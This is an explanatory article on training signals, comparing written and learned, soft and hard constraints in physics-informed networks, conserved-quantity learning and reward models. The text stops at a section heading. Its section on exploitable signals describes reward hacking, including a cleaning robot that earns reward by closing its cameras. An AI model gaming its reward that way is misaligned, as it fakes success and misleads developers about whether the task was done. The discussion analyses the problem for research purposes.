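# Learned soft constraints versus explicitly specified rules as training signals

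## What are written and learned training constraints?

A neural network is a computer program with many adjustable parameters, and training sets them. The training signal is a number that measures how well the network is doing. It is either a loss, which training lowers step by step, or a reward, which training raises. In the simplest case, the signal measures only how far the network's predictions are from recorded data. Often, though, the people building the network know more about what a good output looks like. For instance, a weather forecast should not create water out of nothing, and an answer to a medical question should mention a dangerous drug interaction. A requirement like this becomes a constraint when it is made part of training.

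Training constraints can be specified or learned. A specified rule is one that someone derives or writes down as an equation, a program or a piece of text. A learned constraint gets its content from fitting a model to data. Physics-informed machine learning, where networks solve or imitate physical systems, relies mostly on written equations. Chatbot developers have made heavy use of reward models, which are networks fitted to people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

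### How a constraint enters the signal

The usual recipe adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = data error + weight × violation

The violation is zero when the output satisfies the constraint and grows as the output departs from it. The developer picks the weight on the violation, normally before training starts. *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues, 2021) compares this method with the stricter problem it replaces, which is to minimise the data error while satisfying a differential equation exactly. That problem is often very hard to solve, so physics-informed networks minimise the data error plus a weight times the violation of the equation. The result satisfies the equation only approximately.

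The weight is an exchange rate between the two terms, though it is easily mistaken for a setting that controls how strictly the network must comply. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of a network that had to have at least half of its parameters equal to zero. A systematic search took seven full training runs to find a weight that gave roughly that result. A weight that works on one task may fail on the next, because its effect depends on the units and scale of everything else in the loss. For some problems, no weight produces the required level.

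A constraint can also be included in the loss and have very little effect. In a distillation test case from chemical engineering in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025), a network trained without the constraint violated it by 0.239 on average, and a network trained with a constraint weight of 0.1 violated it by 0.205. Of the weights tested, which ran up to 100, 0.1 gave the best fit to the data.

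Reinforcement learning doesn't need recorded right answers. The model in training, called the policy, produces an output, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of the score for language models: a reward model fitted to human comparisons, a rule-based check of the final answer, and a second language model prompted to act as judge. Each is a proxy for the true reward, which is what the developers actually want and which nobody can compute directly. In the penalty recipe, the data error in the loss pulls the network back towards the facts if the constraint is wrong, whereas in reinforcement learning the score may be the entire signal.

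### Origin, enforcement and executor

Someone who compares "learned soft constraints" with "hard rules" is changing two things at once. Origin is where the content of the constraint comes from: a person specified it, or a fitting procedure learned it. Enforcement is how strictly it binds. A soft constraint works through a penalty, so the network can violate it at a cost. A hard constraint is one the output cannot violate, because the network's architecture or a correction step after it rules the violation out. Learned-soft and specified-hard are only two of the four combinations, and physics supplies an example of each:

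- Specified and soft: the physics-informed networks above. A person wrote the equation, and the loss penalises departures from it.
- Specified and hard: ACE2, a network that imitates a climate model, has a correction step that balances the water budget and removes negative rainfall. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators*, found negative rainfall 33.1% of the time when they left the correction out of both training and forecasting, and 0% when they kept it in both.
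- Learned and soft: Alet, Doblar and colleagues (2021), in *Noether Networks*, built a system that finds a quantity which stays roughly constant in the data, then takes a small step at prediction time to make the forecast keep it more nearly constant.
- Learned and hard: Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, trained a network to output a single energy-like number and computed the system's motion from it in such a way that the number cannot change. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *ConCerNet*, reached the same combination by another route, learning a conserved quantity from trajectories and then deleting whatever part of the predicted motion would alter it.

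*Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019) shows most clearly that enforcement is a separate choice. It imposes the same four written conservation laws in two ways on a network that predicts the effects of clouds and convection. With a penalty, raising the weight reduced violations but increased prediction errors. With the laws built into the architecture, violations fell to about a billionth of a percent, and the prediction error stayed within 3% of the best unconstrained network's. *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks* (Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua, 2017) made hard constraints work with a reasonable amount of computation but found them no better than soft ones. In a small curve-fitting test in *ENFORCE* (2025), a penalty left 4% of test outputs above an upper limit and a hard projection left none, with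 similar accuracy. Judging by these cases, hard enforcement reliably achieves compliance, but whether it also improves accuracy depends on the problem.

The remaining choice is the executor, the person or program that applies a written rule to a particular case. A program can check a conservation law with arithmetic and reach the same verdict every time. A criterion such as "explains the main risks clearly" needs a person or a language model to judge it, and both make mistakes. A false negative is a good output that the signal rejects, and a false positive is a bad output that it accepts.

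*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the executor matters. Plesner and colleagues trained language models on medical, legal and financial questions, each with its own rubric, a list of written criteria carrying positive or negative points. A language-model verifier decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the points add up to the reward. The researchers compared candidate verifiers with stronger reference models using F1, a score that equals 1 for perfect agreement and falls with both false positives and false negatives. On the hard medical questions, one verifier scored 0.54 and another 0.83 using the same criteria. The reference models are fallible too, and the paper treats both people and language models as approximations to a perfect verifier that does not exist.

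A person can write a rule that a learned network then applies. This is normal for rubrics and for a constitution, a written set of principles from which developers produce a language model's training signal. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, note that the wording and layout of a criterion can shift the scores a judge gives. Some developers use both learned networks and ordinary programs to apply rules. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models that predict how an agent's environment will respond to its actions. Their reward combines a language-model judge that uses a rubric with, for part of the data, a program that returns right or wrong, in the ratio 9:1. The developers also had to tailor the judge's instructions to different kinds of content, because a good prediction could otherwise lose points over a timestamp that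 no model could have predicted.

### A spring, with and without friction

A weight on a spring illustrates most of this with simple arithmetic. Two numbers describe its state, the position *q* and the momentum *p*. If there is no friction, and the units make both the mass and the stiffness equal to 1, then *q*² + *p*², which is twice the energy, never changes. If the spring starts stretched and at rest, in state (1, 0), the quantity equals 1. Some time later the true state is (0.6, 0.8), and 0.36 + 0.64 is again 1, so the correct answer does not violate the written law.

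Now suppose the constraint was learned from data but fitted badly, giving *q*² + 1.1*p*². It also starts at 1, but at (0.6, 0.8) it gives 0.36 + 0.704 = 1.064, so it penalises a correct answer. This false negative comes purely from bad learning. If friction then shrinks the swing by 5%, the true later state is (0.57, 0.76), and the written law gives 0.9025. The written law now penalises the correct answer too, because the unchanged equation no longer describes the system.

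| Predicted later state | When it is correct | *q*² + *p*² (start: 1) | *q*² + 1.1*p*² (start: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | no friction | 1.000 | 1.064 |
| (0.57, 0.76) | some friction | 0.9025 | 0.960 |
| (1, 0) | in neither case: the spring has not moved | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With friction, the badly learned law is closer to correct than the written one (0.960 against 0.9025), but only by luck, because the error in its coefficient partly cancels the loss of energy. The coefficient of 1.1 is also much less accurate than good methods achieve. For the frictionless spring, Alet and colleagues recovered *q*² + 1.002*p*², and their predictions with it had an error of 0.0165, against 0.0166 with the true law and 0.0174 with no law.

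The damage a wrong constraint does depends on how strictly it is enforced. In the case with friction, suppose the violation is measured as the squared difference from 1. With a weight of zero, the prediction that gives the lowest loss at this one point is the truth, (0.57, 0.76). A weight of 0.1 moves it to about (0.578, 0.771), and a weight of 1 to about (0.594, 0.792). Hard enforcement moves it to (0.6, 0.8), the frictionless answer, and no amount of data can correct the error. Hard enforcement of the badly learned law also causes an error that data cannot correct. On the frictionless spring, a network that correctly predicts *q* = 0.6 would have to predict *p* = 0.763 instead of 0.8.

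Something similar happened with a real pendulum, which loses a little energy to friction. Greydanus and colleagues report that their network roughly conserved energy even though the pendulum did not, and they call this a fundamental limitation of the design. Alet and colleagues enforced a learned quantity only softly and predicted the same pendulum better. The two systems also differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence about the effect of enforcement.

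The bottom row of the table is a false positive. A network that predicts a frozen spring, (1, 0) forever, satisfies the conservation law perfectly. This does no harm in the penalty recipe, because the data error would be large. Without the data error, the frozen spring is as good a solution as the true motion. Learned constraints can also be degenerate, because a "conserved quantity" that equals the same constant for every state is always conserved and rules out nothing. Alet and colleagues guard against this by keeping a candidate quantity only if enforcing it improves the predictions.

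### Robust, auditable, exploitable

A training signal is robust if it stays correct under distribution shift, when it is applied to cases that differ from the ones it was made for. Applying a law that assumes no friction to a system with friction is one such shift. A network can obey a robust constraint without being robust itself. Beucler and colleagues caution that obeying conservation laws, which hold in any climate, does not guarantee good predictions for the tropics in a warmer climate. In reinforcement learning, training itself produces the shift. A reward model is fitted to outputs from an early version of the policy, the policy then changes, and Ackermann and colleagues ask whether the reward model stays accurate.

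A signal is auditable if a person can find out what it rewards and where it errs. Any physicist would spot the 1.1 in the bad spring law within seconds, whether a colleague or a fitting procedure had put it there, so learned constraints can be auditable too. For the spring, Alet and colleagues searched 72,372 candidate formulas and ended with one short enough to fit on a line. For video, however, they used a network that turns pairs of frames into 64 numbers, and they had to interpret it using heat maps of which parts of the image mattered.

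Written constraints can also hide a relaxed requirement or a worsening model. Ramirez and colleagues point out that lowering a penalty weight relaxes a requirement just as changing a stated limit does, yet it passes for routine tuning. A hard correction can hide errors in the raw prediction. If a correction step rescales every predicted spring state until *q*² + *p*² equals 1, it turns (0.3, 0.4) into (0.6, 0.8). When the loss uses only corrected states, nothing stops the raw prediction from shrinking. Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026), in *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*, saw this happen to rainfall in a climate emulator. Every corrected forecast balanced the water budget to machine precision, but the size of the correction grew from 2.4% to 24.1% over 18 passes through the training data.

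A signal is exploitable if optimisation can satisfy it without meeting its purpose, as with the frozen spring. The standard illustration, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes from a 2016 paper on AI safety, is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess and can earn the reward by closing its cameras. The reward is a single plain sentence, so a signal can be easy to audit and still be exploitable. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what it was meant to measure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a working sign of reward hacking: the measured reward rises from one stage of training to the next while an independent assessment of the task falls. This sign misses some cases, such as exploits that were present from the start or that raise the score without changing quality.

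False positives make exploitation possible, but some are more dangerous than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) attributes the risk of reward hacking to errors that score a bad output above the best one. A bad output with a middling score is less serious, but it can still slow training because the policy may stay near it for a while before improving.

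## Does putting an equation in the loss make a network obey it?

Researchers train a physics-informed neural network to act as the solution of a differential equation. The network takes a position *x* and a time *t* and returns a number *u*, such as the concentration of a chemical at that place and moment. A standard test is one-dimensional convection, in which a pattern moves along a line at constant speed β without changing shape:

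∂*u*/∂*t* + β ∂*u*/∂*x* = 0

Suppose the line runs from 0 to 2π, its two ends join up, and the pattern starts as sin *x*. The solution is then sin(*x* − β*t*), the same wave shifted along by β*t*. Because this solution can be found without a neural network, researchers can use it to measure a network's error exactly.

Matthews and Bihlo (2024), in *PinnDE*, describe the general method, which for convection has four steps:

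1. Choose a finite set of points in space and time, called collocation points.
2. Run the network at each point and differentiate its output with respect to *x* and *t*. Software does this by applying the chain rule through the network's layers, so it needs no grid.
3. Put the derivatives into the left side of the equation. The result is the residual, which is zero wherever the network satisfies the equation. Square it and average over the points.
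4. Add squared errors for the starting pattern and for any mismatch between the two ends.

The complete loss is:

loss = mean of [*u*(*x*, 0) − sin *x*]² + λ × mean of [∂*u*/∂*t* + β ∂*u*/∂*x*]² + mean of [*u*(0, *t*) − *u*(2π, *t*)]²

Here λ is the penalty weight. The loss compares the network with known values of the solution only at *t* = 0, in the first term. The function *u* = 0, the counterpart of the frozen spring, satisfies the convection equation exactly and has the same value at both ends, so only the first term penalizes it.

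### The failures of 2021

Krishnapriyan and colleagues showed that this can fail badly on easy problems. They used a network with four layers of 50 neurons, tried a range of learning rates, and averaged over at least ten random seeds. The network reproduced the wave for small β. They describe the relative error above β = 10 as almost 100%, though their detailed results give 75% at β = 20, 90% at 30 and 96% at 40. On a reaction-diffusion equation, which describes a substance that grows and spreads, the error was 93% with both coefficients set to 5.

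The network was big enough to represent these solutions. Krishnapriyan and colleagues showed this by training the same network on a curriculum that began with a small β and raised it gradually, starting each stage from the weights of the last. The error fell to 1% at β = 20, 2% at 30 and 5% at 40. Their other remedy was to train on one short stretch of time at a time, using the prediction at the end of each stretch as the starting pattern for the next. This cut the error from 93% to 2.4% in the reaction-diffusion case, with the same total number of collocation points, and from 74% to 10.5% for convection at β = 30. Most of the improvements from the two remedies reduced the error by a factor of 10 to 100.

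So the problem was in training, and Krishnapriyan and colleagues attributed it to the penalty. They plotted the loss around trained networks, along the two directions in which it curves most. The surface was smooth at β = 1 but became irregular and lopsided at larger β. Lowering λ made it smoother, but the resulting networks had high errors and did not satisfy the equation. Raising λ at β = 30 reduced the error only a little, so no value of λ worked well.

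They also estimated the penalty's condition number, which measures how strongly a small change in *u* can change the penalty. For convection it grows roughly as (β*N*)², where *N* is the number of grid points along the line, so raising β from 1 to 30 multiplies it by about 900. They treat this as only one of several factors.

### A low loss with the wrong solution

Krishnapriyan and colleagues described the optimiser as stuck at a high loss. Later experiments found failures that are harder to notice because the loss is low. In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary physics-informed networks on convection at β = 50, with 10,201 collocation points. The loss fell to 0.013 on average, but the relative error was 76%.

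A loss of 0.013 is weak evidence of accuracy here. A wave that starts correctly but travels at a speed of 50.2 instead of 50 has a residual of −0.2 cos(*x* − 50.2*t*), which gives a loss of 0.02 if all terms in the loss have equal weight. Its relative error over the whole period is only about 12%, yet on that weighting its loss is higher than that of the network with 76% error. The cause is the factor β. For a moving wave, two terms of size 50 in the equation have to cancel, so a speed error of 0.4% leaves a residual of 0.2, whereas a flat function has no large terms to cancel.

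Some failures do show up in the loss. Xu and colleagues also tested a reaction equation, ∂*u*/∂*t* = ρ*u*(1 − *u*), which *u* = 0 again satisfies exactly. The failed networks ended with a loss of 0.199, high enough for anyone watching it to notice a problem. Predicting zero everywhere would give a loss of about 0.22, all of it from missing the starting pattern.

A network can also achieve a low loss with a wrong answer because the loss checks the equation only at the collocation points. *Astral* (2024) gives an example in which the second derivative must be zero between −1 and 1, and the function must be zero at both ends. The only solution is zero everywhere. But a tent-shaped function, which rises in a straight line to a peak at 0 and falls in a straight line again, has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at the peak. If no collocation point is exactly there, the residual is zero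 however tall the tent is. A nearly correct function can also have a large residual. The function 0.001 sin(1000π*x*) is never more than 0.001 from the solution, but its second derivative reaches nearly 10,000.

Trained networks do something similar. *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (Andersen and Matsubara, 2026) plots the residual between collocation points for a network that failed on convection at β = 50. The network output zero over most of the domain. In the region where its output dropped from the starting wave to zero, the residual was large but dipped sharply at the collocation points. The loss on the training points fell smoothly, while the loss on a separate set of random points stayed high. The network had overfitted, which people usually associate with noisy data, even though the equation was exact.

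*Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing on Structure Preservation* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a temperature problem, where a physics-informed network brought the residual almost to zero but produced a temperature field far from the exact one. An ordinary network fitted to examples of the solution, with no equation in its loss, came much closer.

A low residual can also mislead someone choosing between two trained networks. Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, studied problems with more than one relation to satisfy. In one of them, the network works with a quantity *u* and a second quantity *v*, which should equal the slope of *u*. Musah trained networks in pairs, where one computed *v* from *u*, so the relation always held, and the other produced *v* separately and was penalised for any difference. Breaking this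 relation made the main equation easier to satisfy. In 53 of 64 pairs (83%), the penalised network had the lower residual on the main equation but broke the second relation by more than the permitted tolerance, while its partner passed.

The 83% is probably more representative of weak penalties than of penalties in general, because Musah set the weight at only 0.001. In a separate fluid-flow problem with the weight raised to 1, the penalised network had a residual of 0.112, against 0.006 for the network with the relation built in, so ranking by residual would have correctly picked the latter.

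### Optimisers, precision and sample points

Researchers still disagree about why training stops at these wrong solutions, and part of the dispute is about the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters. Most neural networks are trained with Adam or a similar optimiser, which follows the slope of the loss. Physics-informed losses are extremely steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, and Xu and colleagues explain that slope-following methods make little progress along the flat ones. The usual choice is therefore L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from its recent steps and takes larger steps where the loss is flat. Researchers often run Adam first and then L-BFGS.

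Xu and colleagues argue that L-BFGS stops too early. The standard software ends a round of optimisation when the change between steps drops below 10⁻⁷. Single-precision arithmetic, the default for neural networks, can't resolve relative differences much smaller than about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the software treats small improvements as no progress. When they switched a network that had failed on convection to double precision and resumed training, the loss declined slightly, without rising along the way, and the error fell steeply. This is good evidence, at least for this problem, against the 2021 explanation that the network was trapped behind a barrier in the loss. Training in double precision from the start reduced the error at β = 50 from 76% to 0.7%.

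Andersen and Matsubara reply that double precision works partly because the experiments used so many collocation points. Double precision solved a wave equation with a grid of 10,201 points but failed with 144. They propose penalising the slope of the residual as well as its size, so that sharp dips at the collocation points increase the loss. With this term, the network solved the wave equation on the 144-point grid. Combining the term with double precision reduced the convection error at β = 50 to about 0.0005%, using 800 points in total. They trained for up to a million L-BFGS iterations and took the comparison figures from Xu and colleagues' paper, so longer training may account for some of the difference.

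He and Yuan (2026), in *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone*, ran the most careful comparison of proposed fixes, repeating each one with the same five random seeds. Besides double precision, they tested a network that processes short sequences of time steps, with an added "alignment" penalty when overlapping sequences give different predictions for the same point. The relative errors for convection at β = 50 were:

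| Network | Arithmetic | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | single | 101% | 90% | 81% | 91% | 80% |
| Ordinary | double | 8.0% | 74% | 7.7% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Sequence, with alignment | single | 1.1% | 4.98% | 55% | 39% | 90% |
| Sequence, with alignment | double | 0.6% | 129% | 0.5% | 17% | 2.6% |

Double precision cut four of the ordinary network's five errors from 80% or more to 8% or less, which fits Xu and colleagues' account fairly well. He and Yuan's success count understates this improvement, rising only from zero to one, because they require an error below 5%. The remaining seed doesn't fit the account, and neither does the sequence network's seed 1, which succeeded in single precision but failed completely in double.

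The sequence network never succeeded on convection without the alignment term, and its success with the term depended heavily on the term's weight. In a separate set of runs, it had no successes at weights up to 300 and three out of five at 3,000. He and Yuan also tried a stricter stopping rule for L-BFGS, which lowered the error and made the runs much longer but produced no more successes. An ordinary network can now get good results on these test equations, but a single successful run is weak evidence that a recipe is reliable.

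### Building the condition in

Hard enforcement of the starting and boundary conditions takes only a line of algebra. If *v* is the raw output of the network, define the prediction as:

*u*(*x*, *t*) = sin *x* + *t* × *v*(*x*, *t*)

At *t* = 0 the second part vanishes, so the prediction starts as sin *x* whatever the network outputs. Feeding the network sin *x* and cos *x* instead of *x* makes the two ends of the line match automatically. The convection loss then contains only the residual, so there are no weights to balance. But the equation is still a soft constraint, and *v* can still take values that bring *u* close to zero soon after the start.

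Nguyen, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Hard–Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Boundary-Constrained PDE Solving*, used this kind of construction on a Poisson equation, which describes steady states such as a settled temperature field. The error was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ with soft boundary conditions. Their other two tests are much less informative because the solution is built into the network. For convection, one of the network's inputs is the solution itself, sin(*x* − β*t*). For the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the fixed part of the output is the exact solution. Matthews and Bihlo report that exact starting and boundary conditions lower the error on many problems, but that soft ones typically do better when the solution has kinks or jumps.

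More complicated relations need a correction step. A projection layer replaces the network's prediction with a nearby point that satisfies the constraint. If two outputs must add up to 1 and the network predicts 0.5 and 0.7, the closest valid pair is 0.4 and 0.6. Training measures the error of the corrected pair, so the network adapts to the correction.

For linear constraints like this one, a formula gives the answer. For nonlinear ones, *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* uses an iterative solver in every pass through the network. The equations must be independent of one another, and there can't be more of them than outputs. When the set of valid points has an awkward shape, the valid point the solver finds may not be the nearest one.

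Differential equations are harder to project onto because a derivative depends on how the network behaves around a point and is not one of its outputs. *DAE-HardNet* (Golder, Roy and Hasan, 2025) treats the derivatives as extra variables. Its projection layer adjusts values and derivatives together until they satisfy the equation, and the loss penalises the gap between the adjusted derivatives and the network's actual ones. This penalty is a soft constraint, so the equation holds exactly for the adjusted values and derivatives but only approximately for the function the network computes.

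Golder and colleagues also show that derivatives need separate attention, because a network can predict a value accurately but get its derivative wrong. They trained networks to find the two roots of a quadratic equation from its coefficients, and scored them with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. A network with soft penalties scored 0.9993 on the first root but −1.37 on how that root changes with one of the coefficients. A network with an algebraic projection layer scored 1.0000 on both.

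Hard enforcement can make training much slower. Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich (2025), in *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning*, compared methods on six simulated systems, each with a quantity or relation that must stay fixed. Fast projection kept the average violation near 10⁻⁷, far below what soft penalties achieved. But on a mass and spring, a physics-informed network with soft penalties trained in about five seconds, while one of the more thorough projection methods took over 2.7 hours. Some projection methods also failed to return usable numbers on two of the systems. Spotorno and colleagues gave every method unscaled data and the same untuned settings, which probably made such failures more likely.

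Projection was more accurate than a soft penalty on some systems and less accurate on others. For a rotating rigid body, adding a soft penalty to a network with some built-in physics raised its error from 0.024 to 0.090 and barely reduced the violation, whereas projection lowered the error to 0.019. For a robot arm, a projected network trained on a tenth of the data was far more accurate than a soft-penalty network trained on all of it, but the built-in physics already described the arm's motion completely, leaving nothing to learn. For the mass and spring, where the built-in physics covered little of the motion, the soft-penalty network predicted unseen cases better than the projected one. It also did better on a predator-prey model and, by a small margin, on two orbiting bodies.

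### What a correct rule guarantees

If an equation and its starting and boundary conditions are correct, the true solution has zero loss, which rules out false negatives like the one friction caused for the spring. If the problem has only one solution, no other function can satisfy the equation and conditions everywhere. But training checks only finitely many points, and optimisers stop when the loss is small but not zero. Within those limits, a wrong function can have a loss almost as low as the solution's, and lower than that of functions much closer to the solution. The equation also doesn't guarantee that an optimiser will reach the solution. The fixes that worked on convection all kept the same equation and changed the order of training, the arithmetic, the network or the extra terms in the loss.

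An explicit equation makes some failures easy to detect, because anyone can evaluate the residual at points the network did not train on, without knowing the solution. Andersen and Matsubara's test at 10,000 random points revealed the convection network's failure. Musah recommends checking every relation separately before comparing residuals, which would have caught the networks that broke the second relation.

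A network can still pass such checks when its solution depends little on the physics. Musah added a term to one network that favoured four vortices at chosen places, and the result passed the checks on the second relation, the boundary and the conservation property. When Musah removed the force that was supposed to drive the flow and trained again, about 95% of the total squared vorticity remained, and the network passed the same checks.

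## Can a physical law be learned as well as it can be written?

The researchers in the convection experiments knew the right equation before they started, but people who want to predict how a worn machine or a filmed object will behave often don't. One option is to learn a law from the data. Conserved quantities make a good test of this, because researchers can withhold a known energy formula and check whether training recovers it.

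Alet and colleagues base their method on Noether's theorem, which Emmy Noether published in 1918. Roughly, it pairs every continuous symmetry of a physical system with a quantity that stays constant. Planets attract each other in the same way wherever the whole system is, so momentum stays constant. The laws of motion are the same tomorrow as today, so energy stays constant too. A symmetry is hard to find in recordings because it concerns what would have happened if the whole system had been moved, which the recordings don't show. A conserved quantity is easier to find because it keeps the same value throughout each recording.

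### Learning what to conserve

A Noether network has a predictor, which forecasts the next states of a system, and a function *g*, which turns a state into one or more numbers that should stay constant. The conservation loss measures how far they depart from that:

conservation loss = sum over predicted times *t* of [*g*(starting state) − *g*(predicted state at *t*)]²

This formula doesn't involve the recorded future, so the network can also evaluate it on new cases. It makes each forecast in four steps:

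1. The predictor makes a provisional forecast from the starting state.
2. The conservation loss measures how much *g* changes over that forecast.
3. One gradient step adjusts the predictor's parameters to lower this loss, for this case only.
4. The adjusted predictor makes the final forecast.

Training updates both the predictor and *g* to reduce the error between the final forecast and the actual outcome. A penalty in an ordinary loss acts only on the training cases, whereas this correction also acts on every new case.

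Judging *g* by the forecast error rules out the trivial solution of a constant *g*, which every forecast conserves. If *g* is constant, the conservation loss has zero gradient, so step 3 changes nothing and the final forecast is no better than the provisional one.

A law can also be too strict. If *g* returns the spring's full state, position and momentum, it stays constant only when the spring never moves, so enforcing it pushes the forecast towards no movement. For useful laws between these extremes, Alet and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between training error and error on new cases. The bound shrinks as *g* leaves fewer directions of movement free. Conserving energy leaves one of the spring's two dimensions free, while a constant *g* leaves both free and so doesn't shrink the bound. The proof assumes a simplified class of predictors that obey the law exactly, but their actual networks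 obey it only approximately, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

### Recovering a pendulum's energy

Alet and colleagues used a simulation of an ideal pendulum with angle *q* and momentum *p*, in which *p*² − 3 cos *q* never changes. They had a program list every formula up to a fixed size, leaving out duplicates and any that combined incompatible units, which gave 41,460 candidates. They fitted each formula's free coefficients to make it vary as little as possible along real trajectories, then did the same on random sequences. They kept the 210 formulas that varied about a hundred times less on the real trajectories. This test also removed trivial constants, which vary just as little on random data. They shortlisted the 20 formulas that helped the forecasts most, fine-tuned the predictor with each, and chose the one with the lowest error on the training data.

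The best candidate for the learned law was *p*² − 2.99 cos *q*. The forecasts had an error of 0.0563 without a law, 0.0423 with the learned law and 0.0422 with the true one, so learning the law rather than specifying it barely reduced accuracy.

However, people had supplied much of this law. They chose the state variables, the units and a vocabulary that included cosines and squares, and they required the result to be a conserved quantity. Alet and colleagues note that without this last requirement the formulas would have needed more than twice the depth, which was too deep for the search to reach. They left out a simulated planetary system because even its conserved energy needed too long a formula. The experiment is good evidence that data can fill in the details of a law whose general form people already know, but much weaker evidence that a law can be discovered without that knowledge.

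For a real pendulum, which loses energy to friction, the search found *p*² − 2.39 cos *q*, close to the *p*² − 2.4 cos *q* that people had already fitted to the same data. Softly enforcing the learned formula made forecasts more than ten times as accurate as using no law, and doing the same with the hand-fitted formula worked about equally well. Since the formula's origin made little difference, soft enforcement probably explains why the learned formula outperformed the Hamiltonian network, which conserves its energy exactly. However, the data were few and noisy, and two of the 20 shortlisted formulas made training diverge.

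The gains on video were smaller. Alet and colleagues trained on 311 clips of objects sliding down a ramp, with a neural network as *g*. The base predictor often turned an unfamiliar object into one from the training clips. The learned law slightly improved all four measures of image quality and helped more in later frames. When they enforced it more strictly than in training, taking 500 correction steps instead of one, the forecasts kept improving for about the first 150 steps. Nobody has written down the true law for these pixels, so there is no way to tell how much better a correct law would have done.

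### Choosing a law by how well the data predict each other

*Noether's Razor* (van der Ouderaa, van der Wilk and de Haan, 2024) avoids the trivial constant in a different way. The method starts with a Hamiltonian network, which has energy conservation built in, and learns other conserved quantities such as momentum. By Noether's theorem, each of these corresponds to a transformation of the system, such as shifting it in space for momentum or rotating it for angular momentum. The method averages the network's energy over random transformations of this kind, which makes the energy roughly the same for a system and its shifted or rotated copies.

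An ordinary loss does not favour such a symmetry, because a flexible network can fit the training data equally well without it, and the symmetry only narrows what the network can represent. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues therefore maximise an estimate of the marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model gives the data when averaged over many possible settings of its weights. This equals the product of the probabilities of each piece of data given the pieces before it, so a model scores well if some of the data help it predict the rest. A correct symmetry improves these predictions because a trajectory in one place becomes informative about every other place. A constant corresponds to no transformation, so it provides no such help.

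They compared the learned symmetries with having none and with building in the correct ones. The table gives the mean squared error on new simulated data:

| System | No symmetry | Learned | Built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three oscillators | 0.0000214 | 0.0000099 | 0.0000090 |
| Three bodies under gravity | 0.0016 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| Three bodies, moved elsewhere | 0.0035 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 |

In the last row, the learned symmetry did well under distribution shift, where the unconstrained network did badly. Its small lead over the built-in symmetry may be due to chance. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues could also inspect what the model had learned. They allowed the three-body model up to ten conserved quantities, and it used seven, which closely matched the seven that theory predicts. The built-in version included only three of these, though the other four add no further restriction on the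 energy.

These are small simulated systems, and the method considers only quadratic formulas. The researchers expect that learning richer laws, for instance with a neural network, would be harder and would need extra protection against overfitting.

### Leaving a known law out

A network can also be trained on data that obey a law even if neither its design nor its loss includes the law. Such a network might come to obey the law fairly well, but it does not have a learned constraint in the sense used so far. A Noether network uses a function *g* to measure violations of the law and correct them. A network trained only to fit examples has no such mechanism, so its failures are not evidence against Noether networks.

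Chemistry provides the best-studied case. To simulate a material, researchers calculate the force on every atom, move the atoms for about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), and repeat. Quantum-mechanical calculations of the forces are accurate but slow, so researchers train networks to imitate them. These networks are called machine-learning interatomic potentials, and they can produce forces in two ways:

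- **Gradient forces.** The network predicts the total energy, and software differentiates it with respect to the atoms' positions. The force is minus this gradient. If the atoms travel around any closed path, the forces do zero net work, because the atoms return to the same energy. Forces with this property are conservative.
- **Direct forces.** The network outputs the forces themselves, with nothing tying them to an energy. This avoids the differentiation, which makes each force calculation two to three times as expensive.

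A small force error can matter very little or a great deal, depending on its direction. Suppose a ball moves in a plane and springs pull it towards a central point with a force equal to its distance from that point. Two networks learn this force, with errors of the same size at every point. The first makes the pull 1% too strong. Its forces are still the gradient of an energy, so the ball keeps circling with a constant, slightly wrong energy. The second gets the pull right but adds a sideways push, always anticlockwise, of 1% of the pull. A ball circling anticlockwise then gains about 6% in energy on every lap, so its energy doubles in about 11 laps.

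Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, measure this kind of error by nudging each coordinate and recording how every force component changes. The results form a matrix *J*. For gradient forces, *J* is symmetric: nudging atom A changes the force on atom B exactly as much as nudging B changes the force on A. Their measure is the share of *J* that breaks this rule:

λ = size of (*J* − *J*ᵀ)/2, divided by size of *J*

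Here *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns swapped, and λ is unrelated to the penalty weight in the convection loss. The value of λ is 0 for conservative forces, 1 for forces with no conservative part, and about 0.01 for the sideways push on the ball.

### Water that heats itself

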